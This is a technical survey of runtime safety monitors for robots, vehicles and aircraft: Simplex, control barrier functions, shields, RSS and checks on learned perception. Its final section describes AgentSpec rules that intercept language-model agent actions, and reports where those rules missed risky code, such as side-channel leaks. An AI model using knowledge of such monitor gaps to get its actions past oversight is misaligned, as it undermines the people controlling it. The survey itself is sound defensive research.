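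Industrial robots that share a workspace with people already use such limits, in a method called *speed and separation monitoring*. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) derives an arm's maximum speed from its current distance to the person, the person's speed, and the arm's deceleration, reaction time and sensing error.

The calculated limit also removes the spare distance that the fixed trigger left at low speeds. Suppose a robot is driving at 0.72 m/s on a wet floor, where it can brake at only 0.5 m/s². If the fixed trigger starts the stop at 0.8 m, the robot halts about 4 cm short of the person, even with the worst sensor error. If the calculated limit lets it continue to 0.5 m, it hits the person at about 0.5 m/s. A monitor therefore needs a more accurate model the closer it lets the machine come to the true limit.

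### Switching to a backup controller

In the *Simplex architecture*, the monitor intervenes by handing control to a second controller. An *advanced controller* does the normal work and may contain bugs or machine learning. A simpler *baseline controller* can keep the plant within its safe region, and engineers certify it in advance. They also certify the monitor, called the *decision module*, which switches to the baseline controller when the plant is about to leave that region. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes Simplex as a design for process control about 20 years old. According to *S3A* (2012), engineers have used it in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics.

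The specification must state exactly when the module switches to the baseline controller. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common technique, which is to find the states from which the baseline controller can recover and then shrink that set by the furthest the plant can move in one time step. Suppose a tank's baseline controller can prevent an overflow from any level up to 180 cm, the level rises by at most 2 cm per second, and the module checks it every half second. The module should then switch at 179 cm.

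The decision to switch to a backup controller is easy to get backwards. One example in the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues uses a number that is zero at the edge of the safe set and positive inside it. The printed condition activates the backup controller when this number is above a small threshold, but according to the text, the controller should act near the edge. A program that followed the formula would use the backup controller throughout the safe set except near the edge, where it is needed.

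Simplex also needs a release condition. Hobbs and colleagues call a design *unlatched* if it returns control as soon as the trigger condition ends, and *latched* if it waits for a separate release condition. An unlatched design may switch back and forth rapidly at the edge of the safe set, which wears out motors and alarms passengers.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 is a well-known latched system. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft went into a dive. Auto GCAS levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Throughout the flight, it had been predicting the path the aircraft would follow during this one manoeuvre, so that it could act when that path came too close to the terrain.

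Its designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". Putting non-interference ahead of preventing collisions makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and one said that a single false activation would probably make them do so. The designers therefore measured how late the system could act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not bother an alert pilot.

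### Run-time assurance in ASTM F3269

Aviation engineers call this kind of design *run-time assurance*. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the standard also known as F3269-21, turns it into requirements. The uncertified function can be a commercial product or a human pilot as well as a neural network. Four verified components surround it:

- The *input manager* checks the incoming data.
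- The *safety monitor* compares the behaviour with a trigger threshold.
- The *recovery function* provides the fallback.
- The *switch* ensures that exactly one source controls the output at any time.

The designer must define two limits. The *predefined bounds* mark the edge of the safe states, and crossing them counts as a failure of the whole arrangement. The trigger threshold lies far enough inside these bounds for the recovery to work. To set this distance, the designer must add up every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery, including detection and switching.

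The standard also requires a statement of the protection's *coverage*, meaning the conditions in which at least one monitor can detect the misbehaviour and at least one recovery function can deal with it. Suppose a drone's monitor uses a laser that measures height only below 100 metres, and its recovery function is a parachute that needs at least 30 metres to open. The coverage is then 30 to 100 metres. ASTM requires designers to use the system only within its coverage, so this drone needs another recovery function for take-off and landing.

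ASTM prescribes this way of combining monitors and recovery functions into the coverage. It does not specify how to determine which conditions each can handle or how to compute the trigger threshold.

### Why the check works with any controller

Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) show in *The Safety Filter* that many methods for computing these limits follow one scheme. A *safety filter* consists of a monitor, a fallback and a way of intervening. Before a command takes effect, the monitor checks whether the fallback would still keep the machine safe afterwards. The filter passes the command if so, and otherwise replaces or adjusts it. The fallback is always available as a replacement because the previous check established that it would work from the present state.

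A machine that starts in a state where the fallback works can therefore never reach one where the fallback doesn't. The proof doesn't depend on the main controller, so it holds whether that controller is a route planner, a neural network or a person with a joystick. It also holds if the filter never uses the fallback, as long as the fallback remains available.

In *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) contrast such lookahead with traditional enforcement, which intervenes only when the next step would violate the specification.

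An ideal filter would block only the commands that lead out of the largest possible safe set. Hsu and colleagues write that nobody can compute such a filter for most robots of practical interest. The available methods either block some safe commands or provide less certainty that the system will stay safe.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes the largest safe set directly, by treating the problem as a game between the controller and a disturbance, such as wind or another person. Let g(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest failure, negative if the failure has already happened. The program works backwards in time with the equation

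V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V′(f(x, u, d)) }.

Here f(x, u, d) is the next state if the controller chooses command u and the disturbance is d, and V′ is the value already computed for the following step. The calculation assumes the best command and the worst disturbance, and the outer minimum gives the closest the machine ever comes to failure. When the values stop changing, the states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the safe set, and the best command in each state is the fallback.

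The SMOF models needed a person to divide speed into ranges, whereas this calculation finds the boundary automatically, up to numerical error. It needs the equation f, limits on d and a lot of memory. With 100 values for each variable, two variables require 10,000 grid points and six require a trillion. According to Hsu and colleagues, the calculation is infeasible for general systems with more than six continuous variables. Neural networks can approximate V for larger systems, but the resulting filter comes with no guarantee.

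Simulating only the fallback while the machine runs takes less computation. For each proposed command, the program computes every state the machine could reach if it then switched to the fallback, under any disturbance within the limits. If the machine avoids failure and comes to rest in every case, the command passes. This method handles more variables, but it can block commands that would be safe with a better fallback.

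The same idea works in a building that the robot hasn't mapped. The monitor treats all unseen space as occupied and blocks any command that would leave the robot unable to stop within the space it has seen. Hsu and colleagues prove that this prevents collisions if nothing else moves, so the proof doesn't cover a person stepping out of a doorway.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* h gives each state a number that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. It must satisfy

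max over u of ∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

for every state in the set. In this formula, f(x, u) is the rate at which the state changes under command u. The product ∇h(x) · f(x, u) is therefore the rate at which h changes, negative when the machine is heading for the edge. The function α sets how fast h may fall. It is zero at the edge, where h may not fall at all, and grows further inside. The maximum means that at least one command within the machine's power must comply.

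For the robot and the standing person, let h be the distance that would remain after a full stop. Without the reaction time, to keep the sum short,

h = d − 0.1 − v²/2.

If the robot changes its speed at rate u, then h changes at the rate −v − vu. With α(h) = γh, the condition becomes

u ≤ γh/v − 1.

At the edge of the set, where h = 0, the robot must brake at its full 1.0 m/s². Inside the set it needs less braking, so the brakes can always supply enough, and h is a valid barrier function.

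The constant γ determines how early the filter acts. At 1.0 m/s, with γ = 1 per second, the robot must start slowing gently 1.6 m from the person. With γ = 5 per second, it can keep its speed until 0.8 m but must then brake harder. A switch to full braking could start as late as 0.6 m. The barrier function therefore intervenes more smoothly than the switch, but a low γ makes it intervene sooner. The control rate also limits γ. In the discrete-step version that Hsu and colleagues prove, a filter that runs ten times a second needs a γ below 10 per second.

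At each step, the filter selects the permitted command closest to the one the controller issued. For many machines, this is a *quadratic program*, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Solving it took about half a millisecond on the robot in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026).

Finding h is the hard part. The robot's braking formula provides h immediately, but Hsu and colleagues say that general methods work only for certain kinds of system and scale poorly. An engineer may have to accept an h that covers only a small part of the true safe set.

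### Shields from temporal logic

A *shield* enforces a temporal-logic formula. Its author supplies the formula and a finite model of everything in the surroundings that matters for safety. A program then solves the same kind of game as in the synthesis of safety rules to find every action after which the machine can still obey the formula, whatever the surroundings do. The shield allows all of these actions. A *pre-shield* restricts the controller to them before it chooses, while a *post-shield* replaces the controller's choice if it is unsafe.

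Shields can enforce deadlines as well as limits on the current state. Suppose a robot moves one square per step along a dead-end corridor and must be outside within five steps of a fire alarm. A monitor that checks only the trace would report a missed deadline on the sixth step. A shield never lets the robot go more than five squares in, because the alarm could sound at any time.

Könighofer and colleagues describe *probabilistic shields* for surroundings in which no action is completely safe. These shields block an action if the chance of staying safe afterwards is below a threshold. The designer can tune the threshold, but this approach still allows some accidents by design. Other shields analyse only the next few steps while the system runs. This saves memory, but nobody can guarantee how long each analysis will take, so Könighofer and colleagues recommend it only where the machine can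 safely wait for an answer.

| Method | What the author supplies | What it proves | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability analysis | Equations of motion, limits on disturbances, definition of failure | Safety from every state in the largest safe set, up to numerical error | Memory grows exponentially with the number of variables |
| Control barrier function | Equations of motion and a function h that satisfies the inequality | Safety from every state where h is at least zero | Finding h without losing much of the safe set |
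| Shield | Temporal-logic formula and a finite model | Every allowed action leaves a way to obey the formula | Dividing continuous motion into finitely many states |

The difficulty in the last row is fundamental. Könighofer and colleagues point out that the most permissive enforcement is undecidable for continuous systems in general, so no program can compute it in every case. Engineers have to simplify the model of the motion or accept a stricter filter.

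### Following distance between cars

Cars in traffic pose the approaching robot's problem with a moving obstacle. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) at the company Mobileye as a model whose rules people can inspect. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives its minimum following distance as

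d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max).

The rear car drives at v_r and the front car at v_f. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers during its reaction time ρ, when it may accelerate at up to a. The third is its braking distance if it brakes at only b_min. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance at b_max, the hardest braking the model allows for.

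Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s² (invented values). The distance is

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 m,

or a gap of about two seconds. If both cars are sure to brake at the same 4 m/s², 15 m is enough. If the front car could stop instantly, the rear car would need 65 m.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof that a car that keeps this distance, and responds as prescribed when the gap becomes too small, doesn't hit the car in front. For two cars driving towards each other in one lane, the proof holds only if both respond.

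Researchers disagree about how useful such proofs are on real roads. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) says that RSS prevents all collisions only if everybody follows its rules, and calls it unrealistic to assume that all drivers will always do so exactly. Mobileye's *Vision Zero* (2019) likewise states its guarantee for the case where all agents comply. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends RSS on the grounds that people also drive on "reasonable and foreseeable" assumptions about others. A car that always assumed the worst would be safe but of little use.

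The critics are right about the claim that nobody crashes, but the following distance assumes only that the car in front brakes no harder than b_max, not that its driver obeys RSS. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) states that this assumption excludes some physically possible events, such as a comet bringing the front car to a sudden halt.

Ordinary events can also break the assumption. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the required gap grows by 5 m. A rear car that kept the old distance would, in otherwise worst-case conditions, hit the front car at about 6 m/s. Whoever sets b_max therefore decides which crashes the monitor need not prevent, and has to justify the value with data about real braking.

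RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident, which is weaker than the invariant "the car never collides". The difference helps a court assign blame, but a monitor meant as the last barrier may also have to protect passengers from other people's mistakes. Under RSS, the car should also avoid a crash by another manoeuvre if it can do so safely, but no following distance can guarantee that such a manoeuvre exists.

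### Results from robots in 2026

Several experiments measured how well filters work and what drawbacks they have. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tests a filter on robots controlled by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. *SAGE* (2026) applies a control-barrier filter to robots trained to carry a load together. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) simulates a robot carrying objects near a pair of battery terminals, with an error in the filter's model of the scene that is twice as large as the filter's margin. In *A Closed-Form Geometric Retargeting Solver for Upper Body Humanoid Robot Teleoperation* (2026), a robot copies a person rolling their fists around each other, a movement chosen to make the robot's arms collide.

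| Experiment | Violations without the filter | With the filter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving hazards | Collisions in 65.6% of episodes | 27.3% | Task success 61.4% instead of 62.9%, not a significant change |
| Carrying a load together | 127.5 collision steps per thousand | 1.9 | Task success 59.3% instead of 67.3% |
| Battery terminals | Hazard rate of 26.9% | 9.4% | Task success fell from 44.3% to 37.5% as the filter intervened more often |
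| Copying a person's arms | Self-collision in nearly half of the poses | About 1.3% | Less accurate copying; 4.0 instead of 0.8 milliseconds of computing |

Each of the four filters prevented most violations but not all of them. The percentages aren't comparable, because each experiment defines a violation differently. Even in the first experiment, counting only recorded contacts between the robot and the hazard lowers the rates to 53.9% without the filter and 13.2% with it. Two competing filters did worse in that experiment, with collisions in 35.7% and 49.0% of episodes under the broader definition.

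Training can recover part of the lost performance. In *SAGE*, a new training method left the filter unchanged but raised task success to 71.0%, higher than without any filter, and cut collision steps to 0.5 per thousand. A controller that has learned to avoid the filter's limits needs less correction.

More accurate assumptions about how people move can also prevent unnecessary stops. Standard speed and separation monitoring causes such stops by assuming that a person keeps a constant speed. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the person's measured acceleration to predict the smallest distance between person and robot during a worst-case stop. On a real robot arm, one of the paper's two new methods kept 63% closer to the planned path than the other. This figure doesn't measure the gain over the industrial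 module that the paper also tested.

### When the guarantee no longer holds

A system can be proved safe and still have a collision rate of 27%, because the proof applies to a model of the system. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) make this point about formal methods in general in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, and Hobbs and colleagues write that a guarantee is invalid once the real system departs significantly from its model. *SAGE* describes its remaining collisions as consistent with its guarantee, which covers only the filter's predictions.

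Hsu and colleagues reject the objection that such methods promise "absolute safety", arguing that a guarantee states the conditions under which a certain kind of failure won't happen. That is a fair answer, but it means the specification must include those conditions. If they appear only in the proof, nobody will notice when the machine no longer meets them.

The limits on disturbances are one such condition. A filter computed for gusts of up to 10 m/s does not guarantee safety at 12 m/s, and one computed for gusts of up to 20 m/s would keep the drone much further from every wall. Some filters estimate the disturbance as they run and adjust their limits. Könighofer and colleagues note that a sudden increase in the disturbance can then make the system temporarily unsafe.

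The filter also needs to know the machine's state and surroundings. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* describes a test in which the researchers moved a switch panel but left the filter with the old map. With an old map, a filter protects the place where the panel used to be. In the battery study, the researchers reused margins from another task and found that two kinds of intervention changed neither the hazard rate nor the task success. If a neural network estimates the state, the error in its estimate may have no known limit.

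Proofs also assume that the check happens on time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex is safe only if the decision module and the safety controller run correctly in every cycle, so a crash of the operating system they share removes the protection. The humanoid's control loop was supposed to take 20 milliseconds but took longer in 461 recorded samples, up to 36.8 milliseconds. For designs that verify commands at run time, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) mentions switching to a stored safe sequence of commands if the check takes too long.

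Even an accurate filter can interact badly with the rest of the machine. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose safety system braked when the car strayed from its planned path towards an obstacle. Another component limited how fast the steering could turn at low speed. On a sharp turn into traffic, the slow steering took the car off its path, the safety system braked, and the lower speed restricted the steering further. The car could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. Each component worked correctly by itself, so the fault appears only in a model that contains all of them.

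### Plants with known dynamics and robots among people

For many plants, a calculated limit adds little to what engineers already do. The steam-heated reactor trips at 10 bar because its pressure can rise by 0.2 bar per second during the 5 seconds the trip takes. A monitor that also measured the current rate couldn't safely wait longer when the pressure was rising slowly, because the steam valve might open fully a moment later. The fixed trip point is already the edge of the safe set for this simple model. Equations of motion are more useful where several quantities interact, such as temperature and concentration in a reactor that heats itself. Engineers can measure how these quantities affect each other on the actual plant and repeat the measurements after every change.

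The equations are more useful for a robot because its stopping distance varies so much with its speed, but its model is harder to trust. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies the light-curtain formula from ISO 13855 to a walking robot. The stopping time depends on how the robot balances and where it is in its stride, so the researchers could only use the longest time they had measured as the upper bound. They don't claim that the resulting distance is certified.

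People also add variables to the model. A robot's position, heading and speed take four, and each person's position takes two more, so a robot and two people exceed the six that reachability analysis can handle. More importantly, no equation predicts where a person will go next. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a maximum human speed of 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. This is half the walking speed in ISO 13855, and it shortens the required distance by 18 cm over the robot's reaction and stopping time of 0.23 seconds. The lower speed may be sensible for someone seated at a table, but there is no way to confirm it from the equations of motion.

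If the specification's author assumes the worst about everyone, the robot finds no safe move and stays where it is, which researchers call the *freezing robot* problem. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp after failing to merge onto a moderately busy highway. Filters that adjust their assumptions to observed behaviour let the robot move more freely, but they usually lose the guarantee of safety for all time unless the author adds further assumptions about how people behave.

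## Specifying checks on learned perception and language-model agents

The 0.8 m trigger distance, the safe-speed formula and the control barrier function all take the distance to a person as an input. On a mobile robot, that distance often comes from a neural network that searches camera images for people. Consider the earlier rule

`the Robot shall always satisfy person_distance >= 0.8 | speed <= 0.3`

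When the network detects nobody, `person_distance` still needs a value. A programmer will probably choose a very large one, because an empty corridor shouldn't slow the robot. If the network misses someone, the rule will then be satisfied until the collision.

Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that traditional safety monitors often assume the perception software is right. They give several reasons not to assume this of a neural network. It learns from examples, so nobody has written down exactly what it should do. Engineers can't trace how it reached an answer or test it on every possible image, and it can be wrong while reporting high confidence.

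Sometimes the monitor can avoid using the network. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object without classifying it, so the rule "slow down when anything is within 0.8 m" needs no learned value. This may be enough for a slow robot in a corridor. Ferreira and colleagues explain why it isn't enough for emergency braking in a car, which should stop for a pedestrian but slow only slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser alone can't distinguish the two, and a car that stopped for every object would make little progress. Raw camera images don't help either, because no threshold on pixel brightness can identify a pedestrian. The monitor therefore has to use the network's output, and the specification has to state when to trust it.

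### Checks that remain possible

The table gives an example rule for each kind of check. The figures are invented.

| Check | Example rule | Who or what makes the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | If the light is below 50 lux or rain exceeds 4 mm per hour, drive at 0.3 m/s or less | Explicit |
| Agreement between sensors | If the laser has measured an object within 2.72 m for 0.2 seconds and the camera network reports nothing there, treat it as a person | Explicit |
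| Consistency over time | If a person disappears from the middle of the picture, keep their last position for one second | Explicit |
| Physical plausibility | If a person's position changes by more than 0.5 m in 0.1 seconds, mark the detection as unreliable | Explicit |
| Uncertainty | If ten runs of the network give distances more than 0.5 m apart, use the shortest | The network itself |
| Distance from the training data | If the image differs from the training images by more than a set amount, drive at 0.3 m/s or less | A second learned model |

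The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions, such as place, weather and traffic, in which a system is meant to operate. A light meter and a rain gauge can check the limits in the first row, and a reviewer can ask why the light limit is 50 lux. Ferreira and colleagues find that checks on a network's inputs work well if the domain is clearly defined and the network is reliably free of errors inside it. The second condition is harder to meet, because a network can miss people even in good light. Checking some limits, such as "no roadworks", may need another network, and the rule is then no longer fully explicit.

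The two-sensor rule can reveal a missed person, unlike the RTLola rule on the drone, which only discarded camera detections that the laser didn't confirm. It still needs the laser beam to hit the person, and it also slows the robot for cardboard boxes. The comparison works only for geometry, so a laser can confirm that something is there but not that it is a bicycle.

Rules about time and plausibility rely on facts about the world that hold for any network. For example, people don't vanish, and they don't cover half a metre in a tenth of a second unless they run at 5 m/s. A program can also learn such patterns from data. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor that learns the usual size of a detection at each place in the image, so a reviewer can no longer read the size limit in the specification.

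The last two rules have explicit thresholds, but the quantities compared with them come from learned models. Monte Carlo dropout, a popular method, estimates a network's uncertainty by running it several times on the same input with different random parts switched off and measuring how much the answers vary. To estimate an image's distance from the training data, a second network called an *autoencoder* learns to compress the training images and rebuild them. If it rebuilds a new image badly, that image is probably unlike the training images. But the autoencoder may have learned different features from the network being monitored, so it may rebuild an image well when that network gets the image wrong, or the reverse.

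### From threats to evaluation

The survey by Ferreira and colleagues follows the order in which a designer would build such a monitor, starting with the threats. A network can make errors on ordinary images. An image may also contain something outside the network's categories, such as a dog when the only categories are cars and people. Fog or a faulty camera can spoil the image, and a detector trained in summer may not recognise people in winter coats. Someone may also deliberately alter the scene, for instance by painting false lane markings on a road.

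The next step, which the survey lists among the field's main open challenges, is to turn the safety objective into a requirement that the monitor can check. Most studies skip it and adopt a general goal, such as detecting images unlike the training data. That goal doesn't match the safety objective, because the network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and misread a familiar one. In an earlier comparison by some of the same researchers, most detectors of unfamiliar images produced many false alarms and misses when used to find the network's errors.

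Ferreira and colleagues suggest using the hazard analysis to work out where an error would matter. They cite work showing that a car's failure to detect an obstacle is dangerous only at certain speeds and distances. At 0.3 m/s, the robot in the corridor needs a trigger distance of about 1.0 m even if the person walks towards it, so missing someone 8 m away does no harm. The requirement could therefore be that the network never misses a person within 3 m for more than 0.2 seconds. This is much easier to test than "the network must be reliable". According to the survey, nobody had yet applied the idea to monitors for learned perception.

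The survey describes dozens of techniques for the third step, detection, but draws no firm conclusion about which work best, because researchers evaluate them in different ways and get conflicting results.

The fourth step is the intervention, which in most studies is only raising a flag. The Simplex architecture would switch to a simpler controller, but a simple controller that can drive without learned perception is hard to design. The usual alternatives are to hand control to a human driver, who may not react in time, or to brake hard, which can be dangerous on a motorway. Ferreira and colleagues also mention milder responses. For example, if the network gives similar scores to "car" and "truck", the system could use the broader class "vehicle". A safety rule could go further and treat any object of uncertain class as whichever candidate needs the most protection.

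The survey's last step, evaluation, should cover the whole machine as well as the network, because a perception error such as mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change what the car does.

### Rules about detected objects

In 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her, but the perception software kept reclassifying her, so the car couldn't predict her path. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) uses this accident to argue for formal requirements on perception itself. Signal temporal logic can state conditions on a measured distance, but it cannot refer to "every object in this image". The paper's spatio-temporal perception logic (STPL) adds a way to do so, and operators for the areas that objects occupy.

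One of their requirements is that a new object must receive a class within one second and then keep it until it disappears. In simplified notation, the second part is

G ∀a@x. G ∀b. (b = a → class(b) = class(a)).

Here ∀a means "for every object in the current image", and @x stores the time when the monitor picked object a. The monitor keeps the old value of class(a) and compares it with the class of the same object in later images.

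One test of such formulas used six consecutive images from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. A neural network labelled one object a cyclist in the first two images, a pedestrian in the third and a cyclist again in the fourth, which violates one of them. Another requirement allows the network's confidence in an object to fall by at most 10% within two seconds, unless the camera's frame rate drops. Its confidence in the same object fell by 24%, from 0.75 to 0.57, between the first two images.

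A monitor can check these rules without having the correct labels. If the same object is labeled a cyclist and then a pedestrian, at least one of the labels is wrong. The logic can also express that objects don't jump across the picture, that an object that leaves on the right doesn't reappear on the left a moment later, or that every three-dimensional box around an object contains at least one laser measurement. If a rule is too strict for real networks, whoever wrote it can relax it, for example by requiring the right class in four images out of five.

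The rules depend on the tracking software, which decides whether an object in one image is the same as an object in the next. In the last two KITTI images, the number 2 belongs first to a pedestrian 107 pixels wide and then to a cyclist 189 pixels wide. The apparent drop in confidence for object 2, from 0.80 to 0.62, is therefore due to a numbering error.

A more serious limit is that these rules assume the detector always detects objects. If the network misses a pedestrian in every image, the rules have no object to check. They could have exposed the changing labels in Tempe, but they can't replace a comparison with another sensor.

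The full formula for the class requirement also differs from the sentence that states it. If an object starts without a class, the formula requires it to stay in view for the rest of the recording, whereas the sentence allows it to disappear. For example, if the network classified a car in time and the car then turned into a side street, the formula would count this as a violation.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues check finished recordings. Checking an arbitrary STPL formula can take an impractical amount of computing, but they identify a restricted class of formulas that programs can check efficiently. Their tool found inconsistent labels in public driving data. They also suggest that carmakers could use STPL to state requirements to suppliers. STPL is therefore most useful before a vehicle goes on the road, although onboard software could also check simple rules of this kind.

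### Rules about a network's internal representation

Some conditions are hard to express as a list of objects and boxes. To check whether a robot is holding a cup, for example, an engineer would normally need a detector for "holding", and another for "dropping" if the specification later mentions that. *Embedding temporal logic* (ETL) avoids these detectors by using *embeddings* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*). An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network produces from an image. Images with similar content usually have embeddings that are close together.

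To define a basic statement, the engineer supplies reference images of the condition, a way to measure the distance between embeddings, and a threshold ε. If z is the embedding of the current image and g₁, g₂ and so on are those of the reference images, the monitor computes

δ(z) = the smallest of the distances d(z, g₁), d(z, g₂), …

and the statement is true if δ(z) ≤ ε. The usual temporal operators then combine such statements, so "always avoid scenes like this one" becomes G ¬(δ(z) ≤ ε).

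In one example, the reference images show an object that the robot has not grasped, and the rule requires the object to remain ungrasped. The distance threshold is 0.409, and four successive images have distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The first three satisfy the rule, but the fourth, in which the robot has grasped the object, exceeds the threshold.

An engineer can calculate a braking distance from physics, but must set a threshold such as 0.409 from recordings in which the true answer is known for every image. One method picks the threshold that best balances false alarms against misses. The other, *conformal calibration*, is designed to avoid misses. It finds the largest distance in each recording among the images where the condition holds, then sorts these values. With 40 recordings and an accepted error level of 10%, the threshold is the 37th smallest value. If a new recording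 is made under the same circumstances as the old ones, the monitor has at least a 90% chance of recognising the condition in every image where it holds.

For a last barrier, 90% is low. By the same formula, 99.9% would require at least 999 recordings that contain the condition, which is a lot if the condition is a near-collision. A new building or camera can also invalidate the guarantee.

The author should calibrate a statement that describes the danger. If the statement is "a person is in the way", catching every true case protects the person. If it is "the way is clear", the same method makes the monitor accept every clear scene, and the looser threshold may also admit scenes with a person in them.

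Kapoor and colleagues first tested the logic on 100 journeys by a simulated car. For reaching a goal, the monitor agreed with the true position in 98.6% of images. Conformal calibration raised *recall*, the share of true cases that the monitor caught, from 0.83 to 0.93, but lowered *precision*, the share of its detections that were right, from 0.87 to 0.79. For entering the zone around an obstacle, the condition that matters for safety, calibration lowered recall slightly, from 0.94 to 0.92, so the supposedly safer threshold doesn't always miss fewer cases.

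They then compared ETL with two other embedding-based monitors on simulated robot arms. They scored each monitor by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect monitor.

| Task | ETL | PCA-kmeans (clusters of successful images) | logpZO (statistical model of embeddings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 0.897 | 0.852 | 0.844 |
| Sorting blocks | 0.593 | 0.585 | 0.534 |
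| Picking and placing | 0.961 | 0.815 | 0.992 |
| Average | 0.817 | 0.751 | 0.790 |

ETL's lead is modest, and with conformal thresholds its average drops to 0.789, level with logpZO. All three did poorly at sorting.

On five recordings of real robot arms, ETL scored 0.813 on average and identified the order of the phases correctly in four. Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model that answered questions about the images, scored 0.390. The version tested was a small one from 2024 with 2 billion parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence about newer models. The true answers came from the gripper's position, which a monitor could have read directly. The experiment shows that embeddings can track a condition such as "holding", but an explicit rule would have been simpler and more reliable for this one.

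Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that people can't fully interpret ETL statements and that the method fails when the network gives different situations similar embeddings. The difficulty of interpretation affects review most. An assessor can read an STPL rule and disagree with it. With ETL, the assessor can look at the reference images and test results, but the specification doesn't explain why a scene at 0.40 counts and one at 0.42 doesn't.

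| | STPL | ETL |
|---|---|---|
| Basic statements concern | Detected objects, their classes and positions | Similarity of the whole scene to reference images |
| The author supplies | A formula and a tracked list of objects | A formula, reference images and labelled recordings |
| Where the judgement lies | In the formula, once the network has listed the objects | Largely in the network that computes the embeddings |
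| Typical failure | The network never detects the object | Safe and dangerous scenes have similar embeddings |

### A camera above a production line

Learned perception is easier to monitor on an automatic system than on an autonomous one. A camera above a production line sees the same background every day, and the factory can keep the lighting constant, so the way the line is built largely determines the operational design domain. The objects also move predictably. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor for objects in periodic motion that learns how likely a detection is at each place and time and discards unlikely ones. An engineer could often write the same rule by hand from the speed of the belt. On a street, an object in an unexpected place may be the hazard the monitor is meant to detect, so discarding it would be dangerous.

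### Triggers, checks and enforced actions

A language-model agent acts through software instead of motors. A language model receives a request, chooses an action such as running a program or sending money, reads the result and chooses the next action. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduce a rule language for such agents. Suppose an agent can make bank transfers for its user:

```
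rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is an event, here the moment before the agent makes a transfer. Other rules can start when the surroundings change or the agent finishes its task. The check lists conditions that must all be true for the rule to act, so, unlike an invariant, it describes the dangerous case. The enforced action is one of four kinds: ask the user, stop, carry out a predefined action, or have the language model reconsider its plan.

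AgentSpec sits between the language model and its tools, just as the request checker inside a LAAS-CNRS robot sat between the planner and the hardware. It works without information about how the model reached its decision. A rule that prompts the model to reconsider is weaker than the others, because it leaves the judgement to the component that made the doubtful choice.

The rule is easy to read, but much of its meaning depends on `is_to_family_member`, a separate function in ordinary program code. A reviewer has to read that function too, because if it compares only first names, the rule allows a transfer to the wrong Bob.

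### Results for code, household and driving agents

Wang and colleagues wrote rules by hand for three kinds of agent, then had OpenAI's o1, a language model from 2024, write rules for the same tasks.

| Agent | Handwritten rules | Result | Result with o1's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-writing agent | 25 | Flagged 333 of 422 programs | Caught 87% of risky programs |
| Household robot | 12 | No hazardous task completed | Caught between 71% and 96% of risky cases |
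| Self-driving vehicle | 6 | Obeyed the law in all 8 scenarios | Obeyed it in 5 of 8 |

The code-writing agent received 750 risky requests in 25 categories and produced a program for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. In two categories, the programs did not contain the fault that the request asked for. Without those categories, the share flagged is 91%, which is probably the basis for the paper's claim of over 90%. In the category for possible side-channel leaks, the rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless and let them run.

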